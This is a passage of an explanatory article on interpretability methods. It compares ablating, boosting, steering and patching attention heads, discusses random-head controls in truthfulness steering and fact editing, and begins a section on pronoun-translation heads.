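# Boosting attention heads to improve a language model's performance, and how the evidence differs from ablation

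## What ablating a head tests and what boosting it tests

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models are transformers, which use a stack of layers to turn the text so far into a score for every possible next token. Each layer contains a dozen or more attention heads, small units that run in parallel and copy information from some positions in the text to others. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, and Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120.

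To find out what a head does, researchers usually start by switching it off (ablation) and measuring how much worse the model performs. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers instead strengthen a few heads, without retraining anything, and the model's accuracy on some task goes up. Some of the heads that help contribute very little when the model runs unmodified, so ablation alone would have missed them.

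Ablating (removing) a head and boosting (strengthening) it test different things. A loss of accuracy after ablation shows that the model depends on the head, while a gain after boosting shows only that more of something at that location is enough to help. The difference is easiest to see in the arithmetic of a single layer.

### A layer as a sum

At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. A layer changes this vector only by adding to it:

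x_next = x + Σ_h W_O a_h + MLP output

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, a_h is head h's result at this position, and W_O is that head's own output matrix, which converts a_h into a vector of the stream's length. The MLP block is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately after the heads have added their outputs to the stream. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the layer in this form, also without normalisation, a rescaling step that does not affect the argument.

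*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a head computes a_h. The head multiplies the stream at every position j by a value matrix to get a vector v_j, then takes a weighted average of these vectors, a_h = Σ_j A_j v_j, where the attention weights A_j add up to one. W_O then maps this average back into the stream. Researchers say the head "reads" from the positions with high attention weights and "writes" W_O a_h. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of positions is separable from the content that moves, because one pair of matrices determines the weights and another pair determines what the head extracts and where in the stream that content goes. An experimenter can therefore alter one and leave the other alone.

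The outputs of heads in the same layer add together, so removing one head doesn't change the outputs of the others. But later layers take the altered residual stream as input, so the measured effect of an intervention includes the responses of later heads and MLP blocks. These responses include self-repair, in which other components compensate for part of what the removed head contributed.

### The interventions

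Every intervention in the experiments ahead replaces the term W_O a_h with something else. They differ in what the experimenter supplies.

| Intervention | What the head adds to the stream | What comes from the experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | nothing | nothing |
| Mean ablation | W_O × (average of a_h over reference texts) | an average |
| Scaling | (1 + α) W_O a_h | one number |
| Attention reweighting | W_O × Σ_j A′_j v_j | new attention weights A′ |
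| Steering | W_O (a_h + s) | a vector s, computed beforehand |
| Activation patching | W_O × (a_h from another run) | a value from another text |

Even the simplest of these is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output. By that point W_O has already mixed all the heads together, so the code removed an arbitrary slice of the mixture instead of a single head. The correct method zeroes the head's output before W_O. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, on a task of copying a repeated word, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

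Researchers also disagree about which replacement value to use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a model. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, chose the mean because zeroing also takes the model outside its normal range and can cause backup heads to compensate. But the mean can be abnormal too. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example in which the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, which no input ever produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the same objection to both zeros and means, and describes the alternative of activation patching, which overwrites a component with its value on a different text.

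Scaling is the intervention closest to zero ablation. Kim and colleagues multiply the head's output by 1 + α, with α set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Setting α to −1 would give zero ablation, and setting it to 0 leaves the model unmodified, so ablation and boosting change the same parameter in opposite directions. But performance need not change at a constant rate as α increases, or even in one direction.

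Steering is a different operation, which adds a fixed vector to a head's output. To steer for truthfulness, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) ranks heads by how well a probe, a simple classifier, can read truthfulness from their outputs. For each selected head, the added vector is a "truthful" direction multiplied by the standard deviation of the head's values along that direction and by a strength α.

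Scaling and steering both increase what a head adds to the residual stream, and papers report their results in the same terms, but they support different claims. If scaling helps, the head was already computing something useful on that input, but the amount was too small. Steering adds a vector supplied by the experimenter, so it can help even though the head may have been computing nothing of the kind. Later components receive only the total, so adding W_O s directly to the stream in the same layer would have exactly the same effect as adding s to the head's output. Steering therefore essentially uses the head as a place to add the vector. The result still shows that the vector works when it enters at this depth and along directions that the head's output matrix can produce.

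Attention reweighting lies in between. The experimenter overrides which positions the head attends to, but the content still comes from the prompt and passes through the head's own matrices. A gain from reweighting suggests that the head can extract something useful from the right word but normally puts too little weight on it.

### Necessary, and three meanings of "sufficient"

A head is necessary for a task if performance falls when researchers ablate it. This result is specific to the model, inputs, replacement value and performance measure they used. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of Huang's copying items correctly and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. Ablation cannot lower an accuracy of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, a head can lose much of its influence without changing any answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer in nats (natural-log units), which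 can change in both cases.

On that measure, ablating one of the five top-ranked heads worsened performance by an average of 0.412 nats on copying items that were not used to choose the heads. The average was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. This is good evidence that the model depends on the top-ranked heads. It is much less clear that the model depends on them for copying in particular, since ablating a head that is necessary for nearly every task would also damage copying. The damage to copying exceeded the damage to arithmetic by 0.139 nats, but random sets of heads produced a margin at least that large often enough to give p = 0.078. In a larger rerun, the margin shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

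"Sufficient" causes more trouble, because the literature uses it for at least three things.

A set of components is *sufficient alone* if it performs the task with everything else removed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this faithfulness in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. To test it, they keep a circuit (a selected part of the network) at its normal values, corrupt the rest, and compare the output with the full model's. They test completeness by measuring how badly the model does without the circuit.

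A component is *sufficient to restore* an output if putting its normal value into a damaged run repairs that output. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), which studies a model's decisions about patients' notes, uses a related test of sufficiency. It copies heads' values from the run on one patient's note into the run on another's and measures how much of the decision transfers. It measures necessity by mean-ablating the heads.

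A component can also be *sufficient to improve*, meaning that boosting it raises performance without any other change to the model. Experiments that amplify or steer heads can directly establish only this kind of sufficiency. It is weak, because the boosted head's effect may rely on every other part of the network. It also does not follow from sufficiency to restore. Restoration returns a component to a value it already has on a normal input, so the same replacement in the undamaged run would change nothing. Boosting pushes the component to a value it did not reach on that input. Restoring a head could therefore repair a damaged run completely even if boosting it would not improve an undamaged one.

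### Breaking a good run and repairing a bad one

Researchers typically use activation patching in two directions to test whether a component is necessary to maintain a behavior or sufficient to restore it. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". In noising, researchers run the clean prompt but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the model no longer outputs "Rome", the component was necessary to maintain that answer. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt and insert the component's value from the clean run. If the model then outputs "Rome", that value was sufficient to restore the answer.

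Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose that component C produces the right output only if A and B both work. Noising either one breaks the output, so noising finds both. Denoising only one achieves nothing, because the other is still corrupted. Now suppose that C needs only one of them. Noising either one alone has no effect, because the other still works, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither matters. Denoising either one restores the output.

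Chen and colleagues add the case where A and B each contribute part of a total, which both directions detect. They also point out that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising and so systematically miss members of "or" arrangements. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs only one member of each "or" arrangement, but a circuit whose removal reliably destroys the behaviour must include every member.

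Denoising can miss components that the model relies on. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and produces "Prize". Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution, and so the head looks dispensable. For the same reason, a late component can restore an answer that the model worked out in earlier components.

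Mueller recommends that researchers ablate active components and inject high activations into inactive ones. A component counts as a cause if either ablating it suppresses the behaviour or the injection produces the behaviour. Boosting experiments provide the injection test. This is a looser notion of cause, because a component that can produce a behaviour need not be what normally produces it.

### Two toy models

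Let the margin be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one, so that the model is right when the margin is positive. In the first toy model a single head contributes h and needs to overcome a deficit of 0.5:

margin = h − 0.5, with h = 0.2

Suppose the correct answer's margin over the wrong one is −0.3, so the model answers wrongly, and one head contributes +0.2 to that margin. Ablating the head lowers the margin to −0.5, and the answer is still wrong. Tripling the head's output raises the margin to 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, which makes the answer right. This is the simplest case of a latent head: it already contributed toward the right answer, but too weakly. Ablation has no effect on accuracy here, though it does lower the margin by 0.2. Some heads may therefore look latent only because the experimenter counted right answers instead of measuring the margin.

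Scaling and steering have different effects in the same model. If h were 0 on this input, tripling it would leave the margin at −0.5, whereas adding a steering vector worth 0.6 would raise the margin to +0.1. Mean ablation can also mislead. If h averaged 0.7 over other texts, replacing it with that average would raise the margin to +0.2 and correct the answer. On inputs where a head is unusually weak, mean ablation is therefore a form of boosting.

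Suppose instead that three heads each contribute 0.2 and the deficit is 0.9. The margin is still −0.3, ablating any one head still gives −0.5, and tripling any one still gives +0.1. These figures match the single-head case, but now all three heads contribute equally. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that threshold measures such as accuracy can give all the credit to whichever component happens to push the model over the threshold. Experiments therefore need a random-head control, in which researchers apply the same intervention to heads chosen at random. If boosting those heads helps as much, the experiment has shown that the model benefits from boosting, but not which heads matter.

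The second toy model has two redundant heads:

margin = min(1, h₁ + h₂) − 0.5, with h₁ = h₂ = 1

With both heads active, the margin is +0.5. Each head contributes 1, but their sum is capped at 1, so removing or doubling either head leaves the margin unchanged. Single-head ablation and single-head boosting therefore show no effect, even though removing both heads lowers the margin to −0.5 and makes the answer wrong. Denoising would have revealed their effect, because restoring either head in a run with both set to zero brings the margin back to +0.5.

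Mueller illustrates this kind of saturation with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one throw at a time identifies neither as a cause. The obvious remedy is to remove components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and Llama 3.1 70B has about 13 million. It is uncertain how often real models contain such perfectly redundant heads. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components were active together and truly interchangeable, and thought it more usual for each to add a measurable share. Backup heads, which contribute more after another head is removed, are a related and better documented case.

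### Reading the two results together

Ablating and boosting the same head gives four possible combinations.

| | Boosting raises performance | Boosting does not raise performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablation lowers performance** | The model depends on the head, and more from it would help on some inputs. | The model depends on the head, but its strength is not what limits performance. |
| **Ablation does not lower performance** | The head, or the place where it writes, can help. Nothing follows about its normal role. | No evidence that the head matters, and no proof that it does not. |

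The top left is the strongest combination, particularly when the intervention is scaling, because the model then both relies on the head's output and could use more of it. But the two results usually come from different questions. Kim and colleagues, for instance, ablate heads on items that the model gets right and amplify them on items that it gets wrong. This design is sensible because performance has little room to fall on wrong answers or rise on right ones, but it requires an argument that the head does the same thing in both sets.

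If removing a head hurts the model but boosting it doesn't help, a natural explanation is the "and" arrangement, in which the model needs both heads. Suppose the margin is min(h₁, h₂) − 0.5, with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.6. Removing the first head makes the model wrong, but doubling it has no effect because the second head limits the margin. A boost that is too small, or so large that it disrupts later layers, would also fail to help.

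If boosting a head improves performance but ablating it does not reduce performance, the head may be latent, like the one in the first toy model. It may also be redundant, provided the total has not saturated, or, if the boost was done by steering, it may have had no part in the task. If neither intervention has an effect, the head may be irrelevant or redundant, or the measure may be stuck at its floor or ceiling. The table does not cover heads whose removal *raises* accuracy, which exist and need separate treatment.

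*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a more troubling reason for caution about boosting's successes. It shows that an intervention can produce exactly the intended change in a model's answers through a pathway the model does not normally use. The intervention it studies patches a component along a single direction v and leaves the rest of the component's value unchanged. In the‌ problematic case, v combines two perpendicular directions in equal parts. The component's value along the first differs between the two prompts, but nothing downstream responds to it. The second direction is dormant, meaning that the value along it is the same on both prompts, although changing that value would change the answer. If the prompts differ by d along the first direction, patching along v shifts the component by d/2 along each of the two. The difference along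 the first direction has therefore caused a shift along the second, which changes the answer. An experimenter would naturally conclude that the model stores the relevant fact along v.

Replacing the component's entire value reveals when this has happened, because the dormant part is the same in both runs and so doesn't change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses that comparison to check directions found by an optimiser. Some of them have a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same site, so at least part of their effect is one the network does not produce by itself. This concern is greatest for steering, where the vector comes from outside the network. Scaling a whole head changes the length of its output but not the direction, so it cannot combine directions in this way, although a long enough vector may still trigger downstream responses that ordinary inputs never do.

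### How much ablation proves

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in their survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call head ablation the "strongest available method" for validating explanations of how a model works. They argue partly from history. Early researchers assumed that words with high attention weights were the ones that mattered. Later experiments altered the weights drastically without changing the predictions, and found that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance. Ablation does better because it tests the effect of removing a head. If performance drops when the head is removed, the head was contributing.

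This judgment seems right about attention maps and gradient-based scores, the alternatives the survey compares, but it is less convincing as a ranking of interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using activation patching instead of ablation in most situations, because a well-chosen second prompt changes one property of the input and holds the others fixed, while ablation removes everything the head carries at once. Kadem and Zheng themselves acknowledge that ablation mainly tests necessity and leaves sufficiency open. They also note that zeroing heads can put the model into states that never arise in normal use, which may cause some of the damage, and that two heads with the same function each look unimportant when tested alone.

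Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tests the common inference that a head represents a task if ablation shows the head to be necessary and a probe can read the task from its output. Quirke moves the head's output into a prompt that calls for a different computation. If the head carries "add", then its output from an addition prompt, inserted into a subtraction prompt, should push the model towards adding.

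The clearest case is clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. Ablating five selected heads reduced performance by 1.875 nats on these questions and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Restoring the leading head's normal output over the words of the prompt after ablation reversed 82% of the damage. Quirke then inserted that head's output from a time-addition prompt into a run on a time-subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the inserted output came from a prompt requiring the same computation as the target. The head's output transferred something broad about the prompt rather than the operation itself.

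No head passed Quirke's transfer test cleanly. The test covered only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, in three models of seven to eight billion parameters, so the result doesn't establish a general rule. A failed transfer also doesn't prove that the information is absent. To check the method, Quirke inserted a vector known to encode a task into Qwen. Success rose from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The method may be too weak to override an instruction, regardless of what the head contains.

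Damage from ablating a head, even together with a successful probe, does not establish what the head represents. Boosting the head does not establish this either, because doubling its output doubles everything in it. Any gain in accuracy could come from information about the answer, information about the operation, or general context that happens to help.

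## Truthful answers: steering selected heads, and random heads that work as well

*Inference-Time Intervention*, by Kenneth Li and four colleagues, reports that steering 48 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads made its answers more truthful. They selected heads whose outputs a probe could use to tell whether an answer was true, so the improvement looked like evidence that the model handles truth in those heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the experiment with heads chosen at random. The random heads did much worse than the selected ones when the edit was computed from averages, as in the original method, but often did just as well when Wang and Veitch trained the edit instead.

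### How the method works

TruthfulQA, the benchmark used in both experiments, has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw false answers from people who hold common misconceptions. One is about what scholars once believed about the shape of the Earth, and the reference answer is that they thought it was round. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. Li and colleagues turned these into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false.

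They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads, and recorded the output a_h of every head at the last token of the answer. For each head they trained a probe on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The probe is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the answer is true as

p = sigmoid(w · a_h)

where w is a learned vector of 128 weights and the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For many heads the probe was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The best head, the 18th in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

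Li and colleagues report a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and that of LLaMA-7B's generated answers. They take this as a sign that the model has information about truth that its answers do not express. The two accuracies are hard to compare, though, because the probe only has to classify a finished answer, where guessing would score about 50%, while the model has to produce the answer itself. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can also pick up a difference between true and false answers that no later part of the model responds to.

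To test whether the information could affect the answers, Li and colleagues took the K heads with the highest probe accuracy and pushed the output of each in a "truthful" direction. This direction can be the probe's weight vector w or the difference of means, which is the head's average output over true answers minus its average over false answers, scaled to length one. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the generated answers, one for truth and one for informativeness, and the main score is the product of the two rates. On LLaMA-7B, with each direction at its best strength, the difference of means raised this score from 30.5% to 42.3%, the probe's weights raised it to 34.8%, and a random direction raised it to 31.2%.

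The full intervention replaces each selected head's output as follows:

a_h → a_h + α σ_h θ_h

Here θ_h is the direction, σ_h is the standard deviation along it, and α is the strength, which all the selected heads share. Multiplying by σ_h adjusts the term to each head's scale. The method adds this term at every token the model generates. Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing K and α, so they tried a range of values on a tenth of the questions. The score rose with the strength of the intervention and then fell, and they chose K = 48 and α = 15.

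An α of 15 moves each head's output to values the head would hardly ever produce without steering. Li and colleagues measured σ_h over true and false answers together, so σ_h includes the distance between the two groups, and the average true answer can lie at most about two standard deviations from the average false one. Steering therefore moves the output at least seven times that distance.

The added term is also the same for every text. Its sum over the selected heads in a layer is a constant vector, and Li and colleagues point out that this vector can be stored in the model as an ordinary bias term.

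### Results in 2023 and since

The largest gain came from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, whose score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. These scores are the product of truth and informativeness, although the paper's abstract calls them truthfulness. Alpaca's share of true answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Plain LLaMA-7B gained less. When Li and colleagues used only 5% of the questions, steering raised its score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and doing both raised it to 51.4%.

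Steering also made the models less helpful. As α increased, the model replied "I have no comment" to more questions, which counts as true but is uninformative. With steering, 88.6% of Vicuna's answers were true, but its combined score was 74.0%, which implies that the informative share fell from about 93% to about 84%. Predictions on ordinary web text also got worse.

These results are for models from 2023, and later tests have been much less favourable. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, applied the method to Llama 2. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) gives results for Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, tested several more models, including two instruction-tuned ones. The multiple-choice measure in the table is the share of questions for which the model gives the true answer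 a higher probability than any false one.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (original result) | true × informative | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2-7B | true × informative | 33.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama 2-13B | true × informative | 36.3% | 36.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | true × informative | 48.6% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | true × informative | 46.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | true × informative | 53.2% | 57.0% |
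| Qwen2.5-32B | true × informative | 55.3% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | multiple choice | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | multiple choice | 40.2% | 24.5% |

The research groups used different judges, so scores can't be compared between groups. Still, none of the later models came close to Alpaca's 33-point gain, and four of the eight got worse. On Llama 2-13B, true answers rose from 38.6% to 46.9%, but informative answers fell from 93.9% to 78.5%, which cancelled the benefit almost exactly.

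The evidence on other benchmarks has also become less favorable. In Li and colleagues' study, the vectors computed from TruthfulQA also raised LLaMA-7B's scores on three general question-answering tests, for instance from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. When Yin and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama 2-7B-Chat, steering lowered all three scores by two to four points.

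Zhan and colleagues suspect that the method fails on newer models because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the matrices that produce their keys and values. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B use the same design and improved, although on a different measure. How the heads are ranked seems to matter more. Zhan and colleagues replaced the linear probe with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses each head's output into a short code, and ranked heads by how well the codes separated truthful from untruthful answers. Adding mean-difference vectors at the heads selected this way raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 44.4% instead of lowering it to 24.5%. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) also reports, for a related kind of steering, that the heads that best separate true from false answers on TruthfulQA are not the ones where steering has the largest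 effect.

Other work casts doubt on whether heads need to be selected, or even strengthened. According to *Steering When Necessary* (2025), steering every answer with the same strength can turn correct answers into wrong ones, and steering whole layers sometimes works better than steering heads. The control method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* adjusts the residual stream layer by layer, without selecting heads. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 55.3% to 84.7% but lowered its score on a general knowledge test by seven points. *Steer2Edit* (2026) found that changing attention heads improves truthfulness more than changing MLP blocks, but in several models most of the useful changes weakened heads.

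### The random-head control

Li and colleagues showed that steering all 1,024 heads works less well than steering the selected ones (35.4% against 42.3% on LLaMA-7B). That comparison changes both how many heads are steered and which ones, so it can't show that the selected heads are special. Their main comparisons include steering in a random direction, but not steering a random set of the same number of heads.

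Wang and Veitch ran this control on Alpaca. They took the 16 heads with the highest probe accuracy. They describe 16 as the original number, but Li and colleagues used 48. Wang and Veitch also drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed mean-difference vectors for each set in the same way and tried a range of steering strengths. Steering the probe-selected heads clearly worked better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

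Steering random heads has failed on other tasks too. On mathematics problems, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, found that it left accuracy almost unchanged. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which deals with prompts that contain conflicting instructions, steering a random half of all heads worked much worse than steering heads selected for their direct effect on the output. It also made the output collapse about 17 times as often.

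Wang and Veitch noticed a flaw in this evidence for the selected heads. The same activations determine both which heads to steer and which vectors to add. At a head with low probe accuracy, true and false answers produce nearly the same output, so the difference of their means is mostly noise, and steering the head adds an almost arbitrary vector. The failure of that edit shows that this vector is useless, but a better vector at the same head might have worked. A fair comparison of locations requires the best possible edit at each one.

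### Training the edit

Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit by training it. They rearranged TruthfulQA into pairs of a truthful and an untruthful answer to the same question, with 6,560 pairs for training, and applied IPO (identity preference optimisation), a method for training a model on preferences between answers. For a truthful answer y⁺ and an untruthful answer y⁻, let

g = log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

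where π is the probability that the edited model assigns to an answer and π₀ is the probability under the original model. Before training, g is zero. It grows as the edited model comes to favour the truthful answer more than the original did. Training minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

(g − 1/(2τ))²

IPO therefore targets a fixed gap instead of the widest possible one, which discourages the model from drifting further than necessary. Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which correspond to target gaps from 5 down to 1. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the truthful answer over the untruthful one by about 2.7, and a gap of 5 by about 150.

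To learn how much improvement was possible, they first trained the output matrices of all the heads. Alpaca's answers were then almost always both truthful and informative, far better than under the original steering. So Li and colleagues got a weak result from steering every head because their vectors were limited, and many heads can be changed without making the model unhelpful.

This training used a rank-1 update, the smallest kind of change to a matrix, which adds the product of two trained vectors. To restrict the update to particular heads, Wang and Veitch wrote its effect on the residual stream as an extra term:

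(u · o) × Σ_h W_O b_h

Here o is the concatenated outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and u is a trained vector of the same length. Their dot product u · o is a single number that sets the strength of the edit for the current text. Each b_h is a trained vector that enters the stream through head h's output matrix W_O. Setting b_h to zero for every head outside the chosen set limits the edit to that set. The vector b_h replaces θ_h from the original method, and u · o replaces the fixed strength.

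With this training, the 16 probe-selected heads did about as well as training all 1,024 heads. But the random sets that had failed under the original method often did equally well, so the result is weaker evidence for the probes than it would be alone.

Wang and Veitch repeated the test with one head at a time, because sixteen heads might give the optimiser too much freedom. Of 24 heads drawn at random, 5 matched the best result, and none of these had high probe accuracy. The probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities of fixed answers and not on what the model writes.

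Wang and Veitch conclude that the success of a localised edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. They argue that this holds for edits in general, because a researcher who tested only the 16 heads selected by probes would have seen a nearly perfect result and drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Which claims the random heads defeat

The criticism is right about the inference. If many random locations allow the same improvement, the improvement cannot show that one particular location is where the model handles truth. The trained edits also provide little evidence about whether the probe-selected heads have such a role in the unedited model.

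Training an edit adds information from outside the model. The edit is fitted to thousands of labelled pairs, using gradients that reflect how every later layer responds to a change at this point. A head's output matrix can write along up to 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, and training only has to find one useful direction among them. If the edit works, it shows that a correction can be made through that head, which is the weakest form of sufficiency to improve. In the toy model of a single weak head, adding 0.6 through any other head would also have corrected the answer, without changing which head normally contributes to it.

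Wang and Veitch write that they see no useful sense of localisation in which a location can be only as good as a random alternative. This seems too strong, because a model could normally use a particular head to judge truth even though training can make another head do the same job. Mean-difference steering and Wang and Veitch's trained edits both add something to a head's output, so neither tests whether the model needs that head. A test would have to ablate the probe-selected heads, or patch their outputs between runs, and compare the effect with that of doing the same to random heads.

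The trained edits are also only partly local, because the restriction applies only to b_h, the part that writes to the stream. The vector u still reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the strength of an edit at one random head may depend on what other heads have computed, possibly including heads whose outputs distinguish true from false answers. A single-head edit in this form has 4,096 trained numbers for reading and only 128 for writing.

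Location did matter in the single-head test, since 19 of the 24 heads did not match the best result. If the sample is representative, roughly 200 of Alpaca's heads would match it, but with only 24 draws the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430. Although this is far fewer than all of the heads, it is too many for any single head to be *the* location of truthfulness.

Yin and colleagues avoided the problem with u by training a constant vector for each head, which cannot depend on what other heads compute. They compared several ways of selecting about 3% of a model's heads. For TruthfulQA, they trained with direct preference optimisation, a close relative of IPO. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy.

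| Model | Unedited | Mean-difference vectors, probe-selected heads | Trained vectors, random heads | Trained vectors, probe-selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 29.7% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 32.7% | 54.3% | 56.5% |

How the vector is obtained matters much more here than which heads it is applied to. Trained vectors at random heads beat mean-difference vectors at probe-selected heads by 13 to 26 points. With trained vectors, choosing heads by probe instead of at random adds only about two points on Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B, but more than ten on Llama 2-7B.

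Yin and colleagues also found a better way to select heads than by probe. They trained a scaling factor for every element of every head's output, then selected the heads whose factors had changed most from their starting values. On Gemma-7B this raised TruthfulQA accuracy to 60.5%. Heads selected this way for a different task lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by as much as ten points, and on Llama 2-13B such heads could do worse than random ones. So some heads are easier to steer from than others, and this can be true whether or not the unedited model uses them for the task.

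### Editing facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar mismatch in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which studied changing individual facts in a language model. They worked with MLP layers instead of attention heads, so their results bear on truthful heads only by analogy. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located.

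They used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find where the model carries each fact. Tracing adds random noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the normal values in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's lost probability returns. They changed the fact with ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer (for example, Sweden instead of Spain).

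Hase and colleagues found that facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were no easier to rewrite at that layer. They should have been easier if an edit works best where the fact is stored. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

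One weakness of these figures is that ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and goals, for which the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of these goals was to amplify a fact by raising the probability of an answer the model already gave. This is the closest of their tests to boosting, and even here, knowing where the model carried the fact barely helped predict how well the edit worked.

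Tracing was most informative when the editing task copied the tracing procedure by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway. In that case, tracing explained about 3% of the variation, a small but statistically reliable effect.

Hase and colleagues think that causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a normal run, whereas editing depends on where a change can override that information. They therefore do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing tests which places are sufficient to restore an answer, and its failure to predict editing success shows in practice that these need not be good places to change one. They explain this by saying that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can outweigh what the model accumulates over five or ten others. Wang and Veitch's random heads would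 fit the same explanation if a trained vector at one of them can outweigh what the rest of the network contributes to a false answer.

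## Translating pronouns: heads that help only when made to attend to the right word

Attention reweighting is a better test of a head than steering, because the content still comes from the prompt, not the experimenter. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) applied it to every attention head in several translation models, one at a time. Some heads normally ignore the word that a pronoun refers to, but raise the model's accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points when forced to attend to it. These are the clearest examples of latent heads so far.

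### Choosing a pronoun

English uses "it" for any object, but German nouns are masculine, feminine or neuter, and a pronoun has to match the gender of the noun it refers to, called its antecedent. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "It could get tangled in your hair", where "it" is a bat. The German word for bat, *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so the translation needs *sie* and not *er* or *es*. The bat is mentioned only in the previous sentence, so the correct pronoun can't be determined from this sentence alone.

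Müller and colleagues' test set, ContraPro, contains 12,000 such items from film subtitles, 4,000 for each of the three pronouns. Because of this even split, a model that always preferred *es* would score one third, although "it" corresponds to *es* about four times as often as to *sie* in ordinary training data. The antecedent is in the previous sentence in 7,075 items, in the same sentence in 2,400, and further back in the rest.

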